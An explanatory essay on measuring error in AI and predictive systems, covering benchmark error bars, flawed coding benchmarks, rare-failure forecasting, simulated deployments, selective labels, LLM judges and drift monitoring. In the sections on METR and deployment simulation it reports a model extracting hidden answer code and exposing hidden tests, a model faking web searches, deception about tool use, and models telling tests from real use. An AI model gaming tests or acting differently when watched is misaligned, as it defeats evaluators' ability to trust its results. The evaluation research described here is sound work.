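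Critics such as Leveson object that people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Reviewers can reduce this bias by asking a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous, but that team can also overlook a hazard.

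Littlewood and Strigini object that engineers usually combine the different kinds of evidence informally, so nobody can tell how much confidence the whole argument deserves. They suggest giving each assumption a probability and, to be cautious, treating the system as certain to fail if the assumption is false. An engineer who is 99% sure that the tests match actual use then cannot claim a failure probability below 1%, even after a billion perfect runs. If the argument rests on four assumptions, each held with 99% confidence, the lowest failure probability the engineer can claim could rise to 4%.

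Designers can avoid part of the problem by requiring less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needs a protection system that fails at most once in 10 million demands, its designers can add a second, simpler mechanism that fails at most once in 1,000. Together the two meet the target if they fail independently. Independence is more plausible for a computer and a mechanical switch than for two programs, but it still needs evidence.

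## How much do tests before release say about a general-purpose AI system in use?

A driverless car does one task, and people mostly agree on what counts as a crash, whereas the language model behind a chat service may be used to translate letters, check contracts and repair computer programs. To decide whether to release the model, its developer relies largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

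A sepsis model has one task, which determines how to score it, but a chat system has no fixed task, so no single rule covers its errors. Hospitals validating a model can list the groups of patients they care about. Nobody can list in advance the contexts in which people will use a chat system, so its operational profile is unknown before release. Many of its answers also have no agreed outcome to check against. A hospital can check whether a patient survived, but two lawyers may disagree about whether a summary of a contract leaves out something important.

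Users also adapt to the system, which undermines the assumption that new cases resemble the test cases. People rephrase questions that failed, give up on tasks the system does badly, and try harder ones once the easy ones work, so the mix of inputs depends partly on the system's performance. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) call the variety in how people phrase requests and use the answers "user entropy", and argue that evaluators should measure it instead of treating it as noise.

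Ordinary validation also assumes that the tested model will stay in use long enough for the test to matter. OpenAI deployed four successive models of its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, so there were only a few months to gather evidence about each before the next.

### The error bar on a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average over a sample of questions, so it has a standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates it by treating the questions as a random draw from an infinite population of similar questions. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 questions. If a model answers 84% of them correctly, the standard error is 2.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 90%. Developers often print the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain its lead.

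The usual formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same text, and a model that misunderstands the text may get them all wrong. If the questions come in groups of $m$, and scores within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the formula for panels of judges implies that

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \text{SE}\,\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For example, a model might get 80% right on a test with 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 passages. If its results on all the questions were independent, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. If results on questions about the same passage had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 3.0 points, and the 95% margin of error would grow from ±2.5 to ±5.8 points.

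Miller measured this effect on real benchmarks, using models from Anthropic, where he works. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, making the score about as uncertain as one from 1,000 unrelated questions. MGSM has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and accounting for this repetition nearly doubled the standard error.

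A model can also answer the same question differently on different occasions. Let $x_i$ be the chance that it answers question $i$ correctly, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its score on that question from one attempt to the next. The variance of the average over $n$ independent questions is then

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a third of this variance comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from random variation in its answers. Asking each question many times removes the random variation, but only more questions can reduce the variance from the choice of questions.

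Even then, the error bar describes only how the score might change with another set of questions of the same kind. It doesn't account for the benchmark designers' choice of which kinds of task to include. It is like the margin of error from testing a medical model in one hospital, which doesn't include $\tau$, the variation between hospitals. Someone who wants to know how a model will do on a new kind of task needs both the error bar and an estimate of how much scores vary between kinds of task.

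### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

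About 12% of the benchmarks took all their questions from easily obtained data, and another 27% took some that way. Only 17% used any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks, so most benchmarks lack the random sampling that an error bar assumes. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are rough, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

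A test's results can mislead because of where its questions come from, and this is easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model could do well on AIME and still fail on the larger numbers in an engineer's calculation.

Another way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and rankings from tests of different abilities should be less similar. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and calculated the rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly. Among capability benchmarks, a reasoning test often correlated as strongly with a knowledge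 test as with another reasoning test.

Weak agreement between bias tests doesn't prove that any of them is bad, because two research teams can mean different things by "bias" and both measure what they intended. But different definitions don't easily explain the results of BBQ, a test of social bias. Its ranking of models by accuracy is closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests, so a model might improve its score just by reasoning better. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report with new commercial models.

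The strong agreement between capability tests may also be partly due to the choice of models. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest will score above the smallest on almost any test. A buyer choosing between three leading models can't assume that the tests would rank them as consistently.

### Faulty tests and memorized answers

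SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming for some time. It consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a repair. It succeeds if the repaired program passes automated tests that the model is not shown.

OpenAI helped select the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and abandoned the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that was not in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

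That makes 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set, even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% were flawed. If those 82 problems rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, and the flawed problems could account for much of the gap between that score and 100%.

Memorization, by contrast, raises the score. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the auditors judged almost impossible to solve. Because some errors raise the score and others lower it, the score is neither an upper nor a lower limit on a model's ability.

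OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. If 30% are broken, a model that passes 80% of all the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks can be passed with an incomplete repair, so a pass on one of them may mean very little.

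### Passing a test and doing acceptable work

Even a sound automated test checks only part of what a user wants. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code, to review 296 AI-written repairs to projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them which repairs came from an AI system. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness, it found that they would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that had passed the tests.

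To make that adjustment, METR also gave the maintainers repairs by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a raw rate of 34% for an AI model would become 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

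The maintainers often objected to the quality of the code, but some repairs also broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the fault. The AI systems had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human programmer could have revised the work after a first review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. METR therefore doesn't claim that AI systems can't produce acceptable work, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. But its result shows that a pass rate of 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance of getting usable code.

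### When the definition of failure decides the result

METR is best known for estimating a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model can run.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In another, it packed a program into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. METR had to decide how to score these attempts:

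| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Changing the scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while the two ends of the interval in the top row differ by a factor of eight. More test runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which row to use.

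Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard practice, and it suits an employer who wants the work done within the rules. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried might find the resulting 11.3 hours too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a long time horizon. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

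### From ten thousand prompts to a billion uses

An evaluator who sees no failures in 10,000 random test prompts can conclude, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would still produce 300,000 failures. Popular language models handle billions of requests a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

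Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information from each prompt. A model's answers vary, so even a prompt that it refuses ninety-nine times may succeed on the hundredth. Each prompt therefore has a probability of producing the harmful output, and that probability can be informative even when no harmful output appears in the test. Their method goes as follows:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, say 1,000, from the same distribution as the prompts expected in use.
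2. For each prompt, estimate the probability $p$ of the harmful output. Evaluators can sample many answers or, much more cheaply, calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful text.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
4. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores, and note what share of all prompts score at least as high as each.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$.
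6. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000. The score there, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000.

Suppose the tenth-worst prompt in 1,000 produces the harmful output once in $10^8$ tries, and the worst does so once in $10^4$. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, between a 1-in-100 prompt and a 1-in-1,000 prompt. A straight line means the exponent halves again with every further factor of ten. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then produce the harmful output once in 100 tries, and the worst in 100,000 once in ten. A test that recorded one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no harmful output.

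The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of populations, the distribution of the largest values approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which gives a straight line on this scale.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests to Anthropic's Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, as were 72% of the forecasts across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

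Even a margin as wide as a factor of ten can be enough to tell a developer whether a failure is likely to appear soon after release. But the method is less reliable for a real deployment than these results suggest. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, while a deployment of a billion prompts is a million times larger than a test set of 1,000. The line depends on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can tilt it. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did, but people who want dangerous instructions will change their prompts until something works.

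### Tests built from past conversations

Developers of established chat services have records of what people asked the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses such records:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations from users who allow it, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
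3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have another model grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and search them for new kinds.
5. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

This is close to the statistical testing that software engineers recommend, because the inputs occur roughly as often as they do in actual use. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. For kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time.

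However, a simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as for the previous model, did nearly as well. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20. Eleven kinds changed in rate by at least half, and the simulation was closer for 8 of those, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

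The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own users. The large errors remained, so the main problem was a difference between the simulated system and the real one, not a change in what people asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

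The grader has the same weakness as a software tester's oracle. If it never detects a form of deception, the forecast and the measured rate for that form will both be zero, so the forecast will look perfect.

The forecasts are averages over only part of ChatGPT's use. The main study left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, and it simulated only one reply at a time. A sample of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

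Systems that act through other software are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely send real emails or delete real files. OpenAI tried having another model imitate the software's responses. When a third model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test used programming work by OpenAI's own employees, and the imitator had access to copies of the code and records of past responses.

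Outsiders don't have such records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The test still correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more.

Real conversations are also useful because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which makes its test results a less reliable guide to how it behaves in use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from users. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

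### Task demands and repeated success

A developer with no past conversations from a new use could try to predict a model's success from what each task requires. ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates tasks on 18 scales, including how much reasoning and specialist knowledge they require. Evaluators use a model's test results to estimate the level it can handle on each scale, then compare those levels with the ratings of a new task. For example, they can predict that a model that handles difficult reasoning but only basic legal knowledge will probably fail on a contract that needs a lot of both, even if no benchmark includes contracts.

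Rating tasks by what they demand replaces a list of contexts with a much shorter list of demands. This works only if the scales include whatever makes the new task hard. A model might handle every rated demand and still fail because a company's files use an unusual format.

An average success rate is also a poor guide to whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, will succeed repeatedly. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. One always solves the same 80% of tasks, while the other has an 80% chance of success each time it tries any task. If a company needs the same task done five days in a row, the first agent will succeed every day on 80% of tasks, while the second has only a 33% chance of doing so on any task, because $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Measures of agent reliability therefore include the consistency of repeated runs. The first agent is better for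 routine work once its owner knows which tasks it can do, but the second may be better when someone can check the result and try again.

### Starting from the setting

Unlike these methods, which all start with a model, *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes starting with the organization that will use it. Evaluators interview the people who will choose the system, work with it or be affected by it, and ask what they need to know. The evaluators then turn each concern into something they can observe, and record which questions they can answer by testing the model and which require watching people at work.

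In one example, a rail company wants software to rank job applicants and a chatbot to discuss them with its recruiters. Managers ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether staff will lose skills by relying on it. A benchmark could measure how well the software ranks applications, but recruiters short of time may look only at the top few names. An error that moves a good applicant from third place to thirtieth would then matter far more than one that moves an applicant from thirtieth to sixtieth. The evaluators would not know this without studying how the recruiters work.

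The example is only an illustration, and Holmes and colleagues report no measurements showing that an evaluation designed this way predicts results better than a standard benchmark. The method would mainly prevent people from measuring the wrong thing, but it can't reduce the number of cases they need.

### Broad tests or evidence from the setting?

Some evaluators think a wide range of benchmarks predicts usefulness well enough for most decisions. The agreement between capability tests supports this view, because a model that ranks high on many of them will probably rank high on the next one. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol. After rejecting all three time horizons, it judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Broad tests are also easy to repeat, so a developer can run them on every new version.

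Schwartz and Waters think that this evidence leaves out what organizations most need to know. They compare benchmarks to clinical trials, from which a city planner can't learn how a virus will spread through a particular school system. A manager who knows that a model has an "11% hallucination rate" still doesn't know which statements it gets wrong, for which users, or whether anyone will notice. They cite a workplace study in which generative AI led employees to take on more tasks and work more intensely, which no capability score would have revealed. Schwartz and Waters lead an organization that runs sponsored trials of AI in realistic use, so they have a stake in the argument, but they present such trials as a supplement to benchmarks.

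The two sides disagree less once they distinguish ranking models from estimating error rates. Good evidence supports using broad capability tests for rough rankings, but a company can't learn from a ranking how often a model will fail at the company's own work. The argument for broad tests is also much weaker for safety, where even benchmarks of the same concept often rank models differently.

Local evidence is more relevant, but it is slow to collect and soon out of date. If the rail company's recruiters check 200 of the software's decisions by hand, they can estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 4 percentage points. Their list of what matters would still be useful if the supplier replaced the model, but they would have to check another 200 decisions to estimate the new error rate.

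## What can be learned about error after a system is released?

Once people use a system, its developer no longer has to guess what they will ask. But use doesn't always reveal whether the system's answers were right. The rail company's recruiters, for example, mostly interview the applicants whom the software ranks near the top. If the software ranks an excellent applicant sixtieth, the company will probably never find out.

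### Outcomes that never appear

Statisticians call labels selective when someone's decision determines which outcomes become known. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them.

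Suppose a lender approves the 70% of applicants who its model predicts will repay, and 5% of them default. The model's error rate over all applicants is between 3.5%, if everyone it rejected would have defaulted, and 33.5%, if they would all have repaid. To get a single estimate, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that past decisions depended on nothing relevant outside the recorded facts, and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. A judge who was swayed by a defendant's unrecorded behavior in court violates the first condition. The second fails when some people are so easy for humans to classify that they never enter the labelled data, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out. Reweighting the labelled data can't make up for their absence.

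Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured the harm this bias did at Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments. It had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected, and 66% of those borrowers fell that far behind. Estimates of the models' AUROC based on accepted applicants alone typically missed the true value by 0.12, and reweighting did not improve them.

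The researchers, three of whom worked at Monedo at the time, did much better when they simulated outcomes for the rejected applicants. They drew each outcome at random, using the default risk an earlier model had assigned to that applicant, and averaged the results over many draws. This cut the typical error to 0.01. The method depends on the earlier model's estimates being reasonable, and the researchers could check it only because some applicants had been approved at random.

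Selective labels can reverse a model's ranking of risk. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and 50 of them have heart disease that an ECG can't show. Doctors send 45 of the 50 for a definitive test because of other symptoms, along with 50 of the 950 healthy patients. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG. Doctors test nearly all of them and find disease in 25%. Among tested patients, 47% of those with a normal ECG are ill, so a model trained on the test results would predict a higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with an abnormal one.

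In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an ECG which emergency patients would need a stent or bypass. Among patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.77. Among untested patients it was between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than guessing. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had no artery results for the untested patients and instead scored those predictions against serious heart events in the next 30 days. But models trained only on kinds of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 on the same substitute outcome. The change of outcome is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

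Random exceptions like Monedo's fill the gap directly, but they can be expensive. About 1,300 of its 1,967 random loans went bad. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 in their profit calculations. At that size, losing the full amount of every bad loan would cost about $490,000, though Monedo would have made some of those loans anyway. If the sample were divided among twenty regions, each would have only about 98 loans on average. Some exceptions are also unacceptable, such as releasing defendants whom a court considers dangerous just to see what they do.

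### Predictions that change the outcome

Unlike a lender's decision, which hides an outcome, a doctor's treatment can change it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids and the patient's blood pressure stays stable, so the alert looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

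Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a 60% risk of shock and another 900 a 2% risk. Treatment prevents two thirds of the cases among the 100.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among flagged patients | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Shock among other patients | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Alerts that look correct | 60% | 20% |
| Cases the model seems to catch | 77% | 53% |

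The alerts have spared 40 patients from shock, but the model looks worse by every measure in the table. It would look even worse if the treatment were more effective. If the hospital recalibrated the model to fit its new records, the model would give the same 100 patients a predicted risk of 20%. Doctors might then stop treating them, in which case 60 would go into shock.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have a good prognosis. But fast-growing tumours respond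 better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survived six months. Under the new policy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 30 with fast-growing ones do. Using the model has led to 20 more deaths within six months, yet its AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

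Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC after release implies in a simplified setting. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier practice | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
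| Those with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In real hospitals, earlier treatment varied and patients change, so a fall in AUROC might only mean that the model works poorly on new patients. The table is therefore a poor guide for monitoring, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for reviewing models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper trial. It does refute the common assumption that a stable or rising AUROC means a model is safe.

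There is a proof that if a model was calibrated before release and remains calibrated while doctors act on it, then either no treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the patients concerned. Such a model is useless for choosing treatments, though a hospital could still use it to plan how many beds it needs.

### Silent running and trials

Running the model silently before release, as Valan and colleagues recommend, avoids feedback because its alerts can't affect the outcomes. Doctors still treat patients who look ill to them, so a silent run measures error under existing care, and some correct predictions will look false. A silent run also can't measure how staff will respond to the alerts, and it ends when the model goes into use.

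Silent running is less informative for a chat system. Evaluators can grade replies that no user sees, as OpenAI did with its simulated conversations, but they can't observe whether a user would have believed them.

A trial can measure whether patients are better off with the model. In a cluster-randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which wards or doctors use the model, then compare patients' outcomes between the two groups. The model can also run in the comparison group with its predictions hidden from staff, which gives an error rate unaffected by the model's influence on care.

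Such trials need many patients, because patients in the same ward share staff and habits. Suppose a trial covers 20 wards with 100 patients each, and outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.02. By the formula for panels of judges, the 2,000 patients give about as much information as 670 independent ones. Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials are costly and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. If a developer replaces its language model every few months, a trial would have to study a question that stays relevant for longer, such as whether a company should use this type of assistant at all.

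Researchers can also build a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment. Its predictions don't become wrong merely because a doctor acts on them. But the researchers need data from randomized trials, or must assume they have recorded everything that influenced past treatment.

### Checking a random sample

Most conversations with a chat system never produce an outcome, so someone has to read the replies and judge them. To estimate an error rate of about $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, reviewers need a random sample of about

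$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Estimating an error rate near 5% with a margin of error of one percentage point requires checking about 1,800 replies, whether the system has given a million or a billion. At three minutes each, the checks take about 90 hours. The same margin in each of twenty subjects would require about 36,000 checks, or 1,800 hours.

An automated judge, usually another language model, can grade every reply cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference corrects for them. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the principle as accepting that the judge is biased and measuring the bias with a small set of human judgements. If $\bar g_{\text{all}}$ is the share of all replies that the judge accepts, and $\bar g_{\text{checked}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{checked}}$ are the shares that the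 judge and the humans accept in a random subset, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar g_{\text{all}} + \big(\bar h_{\text{checked}} - \bar g_{\text{checked}}\big)$$

Suppose the judge accepts 85% of 10,000 replies. Reviewers check a random 200 of the 10,000 and accept 156, or 78%. The judge accepted 168 of the same 200, or 84%, including 16 that the reviewers rejected, and it rejected 4 that they accepted. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 6 points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 replies is $85 - 6 = 79\%$.

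The standard error of this estimate is 2.2 points, compared with 2.9 points for the 200 human judgements alone. Without the judge, the reviewers would have had to check about 350 replies to reach the same precision. The judge's raw figure of 85% has a standard error of less than 0.4 points, but it is wrong by about 6 points. Having the judge grade more replies would reduce the standard error but would not correct the 6-point error.

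The number of human checks saved depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the humans'. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them and there are plenty of judged replies, the best version of the method makes each human check worth up to $1/(1-\rho^2)$ checks. In the example $\rho^2$ is about 0.48, so each check is worth nearly two. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and considers one below 0.2 too poor to use. Arawjo's software also does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels. The correction is needed even when agreement is high, because in his simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, tests on raw judge scores were most likely to report a false difference when agreement with humans was "almost perfect".

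### A judge whose errors vary

The correction is right on average for the population that the human checks came from. It can fail when an evaluator reuses it elsewhere. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. If it accepts 75% of all replies, the true share of good ones is

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.40}{0.90 - 0.40} = 70\%$$

On legal questions, the judge might accept a larger share of bad replies, say 60%. If only half of the legal replies were good, it would still accept $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 75\%$ of all legal replies. An evaluator who used the old correction would report that 70% of the replies were good, when only 50% were.

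*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one LLM judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excludes the true difference of 4.8.

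Evaluators therefore need human checks in every context where the automated judge may behave differently, even though the judge reduces the work of estimating an average. If the 200 checks in the earlier example were split equally among twenty subjects, each subject would have ten, which is below Arawjo's minimum.

### Drift alarms

Many companies monitor inputs because they are available immediately and don't need to be labeled. A drift alarm compares recent inputs with those from an earlier period and warns engineers when the difference is larger than chance would explain. If a service receives 10,000 questions a day and the share in Spanish rises from 10% to 15%, the change is far too large to be due to chance.

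An alarm that detects a change in a system's inputs may go off even though the error rate has stayed the same. For example, if the system gets 4% of questions wrong in every language, an increase in Spanish questions won't change its error rate. An input alarm can also miss a change that does cause errors. When a government changes a tax rule, people may keep asking the same questions, but the old answers become wrong. This is called concept shift. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, name drift and missing outcomes among the main difficulties of monitoring systems in use.

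Alarms that detect changes in a system's inputs become too sensitive when the system is heavily used. With a million questions a day, a rise in the share in Spanish from 10% to 10.15% is more than three standard errors. An engineer who monitors 100 features, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, will get an average of one false alarm a day and may soon ignore the alarms.

An alarm based on checked replies tracks error directly but reacts more slowly. Suppose reviewers check 400 random replies a week, the usual error rate is 5%, and the alarm sounds at 31 errors or more. It will sound by chance about once every two years, and will usually detect a doubling of the error rate within a week. But if the error rate rises from 5% to 50% in a subject that makes up 2% of use, the overall rate rises only to 5.9%. The reviewers would expect about 24 errors instead of 20, so the alarm would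 usually not sound.

### Incident reports

Companies and regulators also collect reports of things that went wrong. These can reveal kinds of failure that no one thought to test for, but they are a poor basis for an error rate. On average, if a system has $N$ uses, fails at a rate $r$, and a share $d$ of its failures is both noticed and reported, the number of reports is

$$C = N \times r \times d$$

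The number of incidents reported for a system depends on how much it is used and how many of its failures are detected, as well as on how often it fails. Suppose one assistant has 40 reported incidents in 10 million uses and another has 10 in one million. The second has 2.5 times as many reports per use. If the first company detects 80% of its assistant's failures and the second only 20%, the second assistant fails ten times as often.

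Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that American reports of crashes involving automated cars don't include the distance driven. Several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. To calculate crash rates for Waymo's cars, researchers also needed the mileage.

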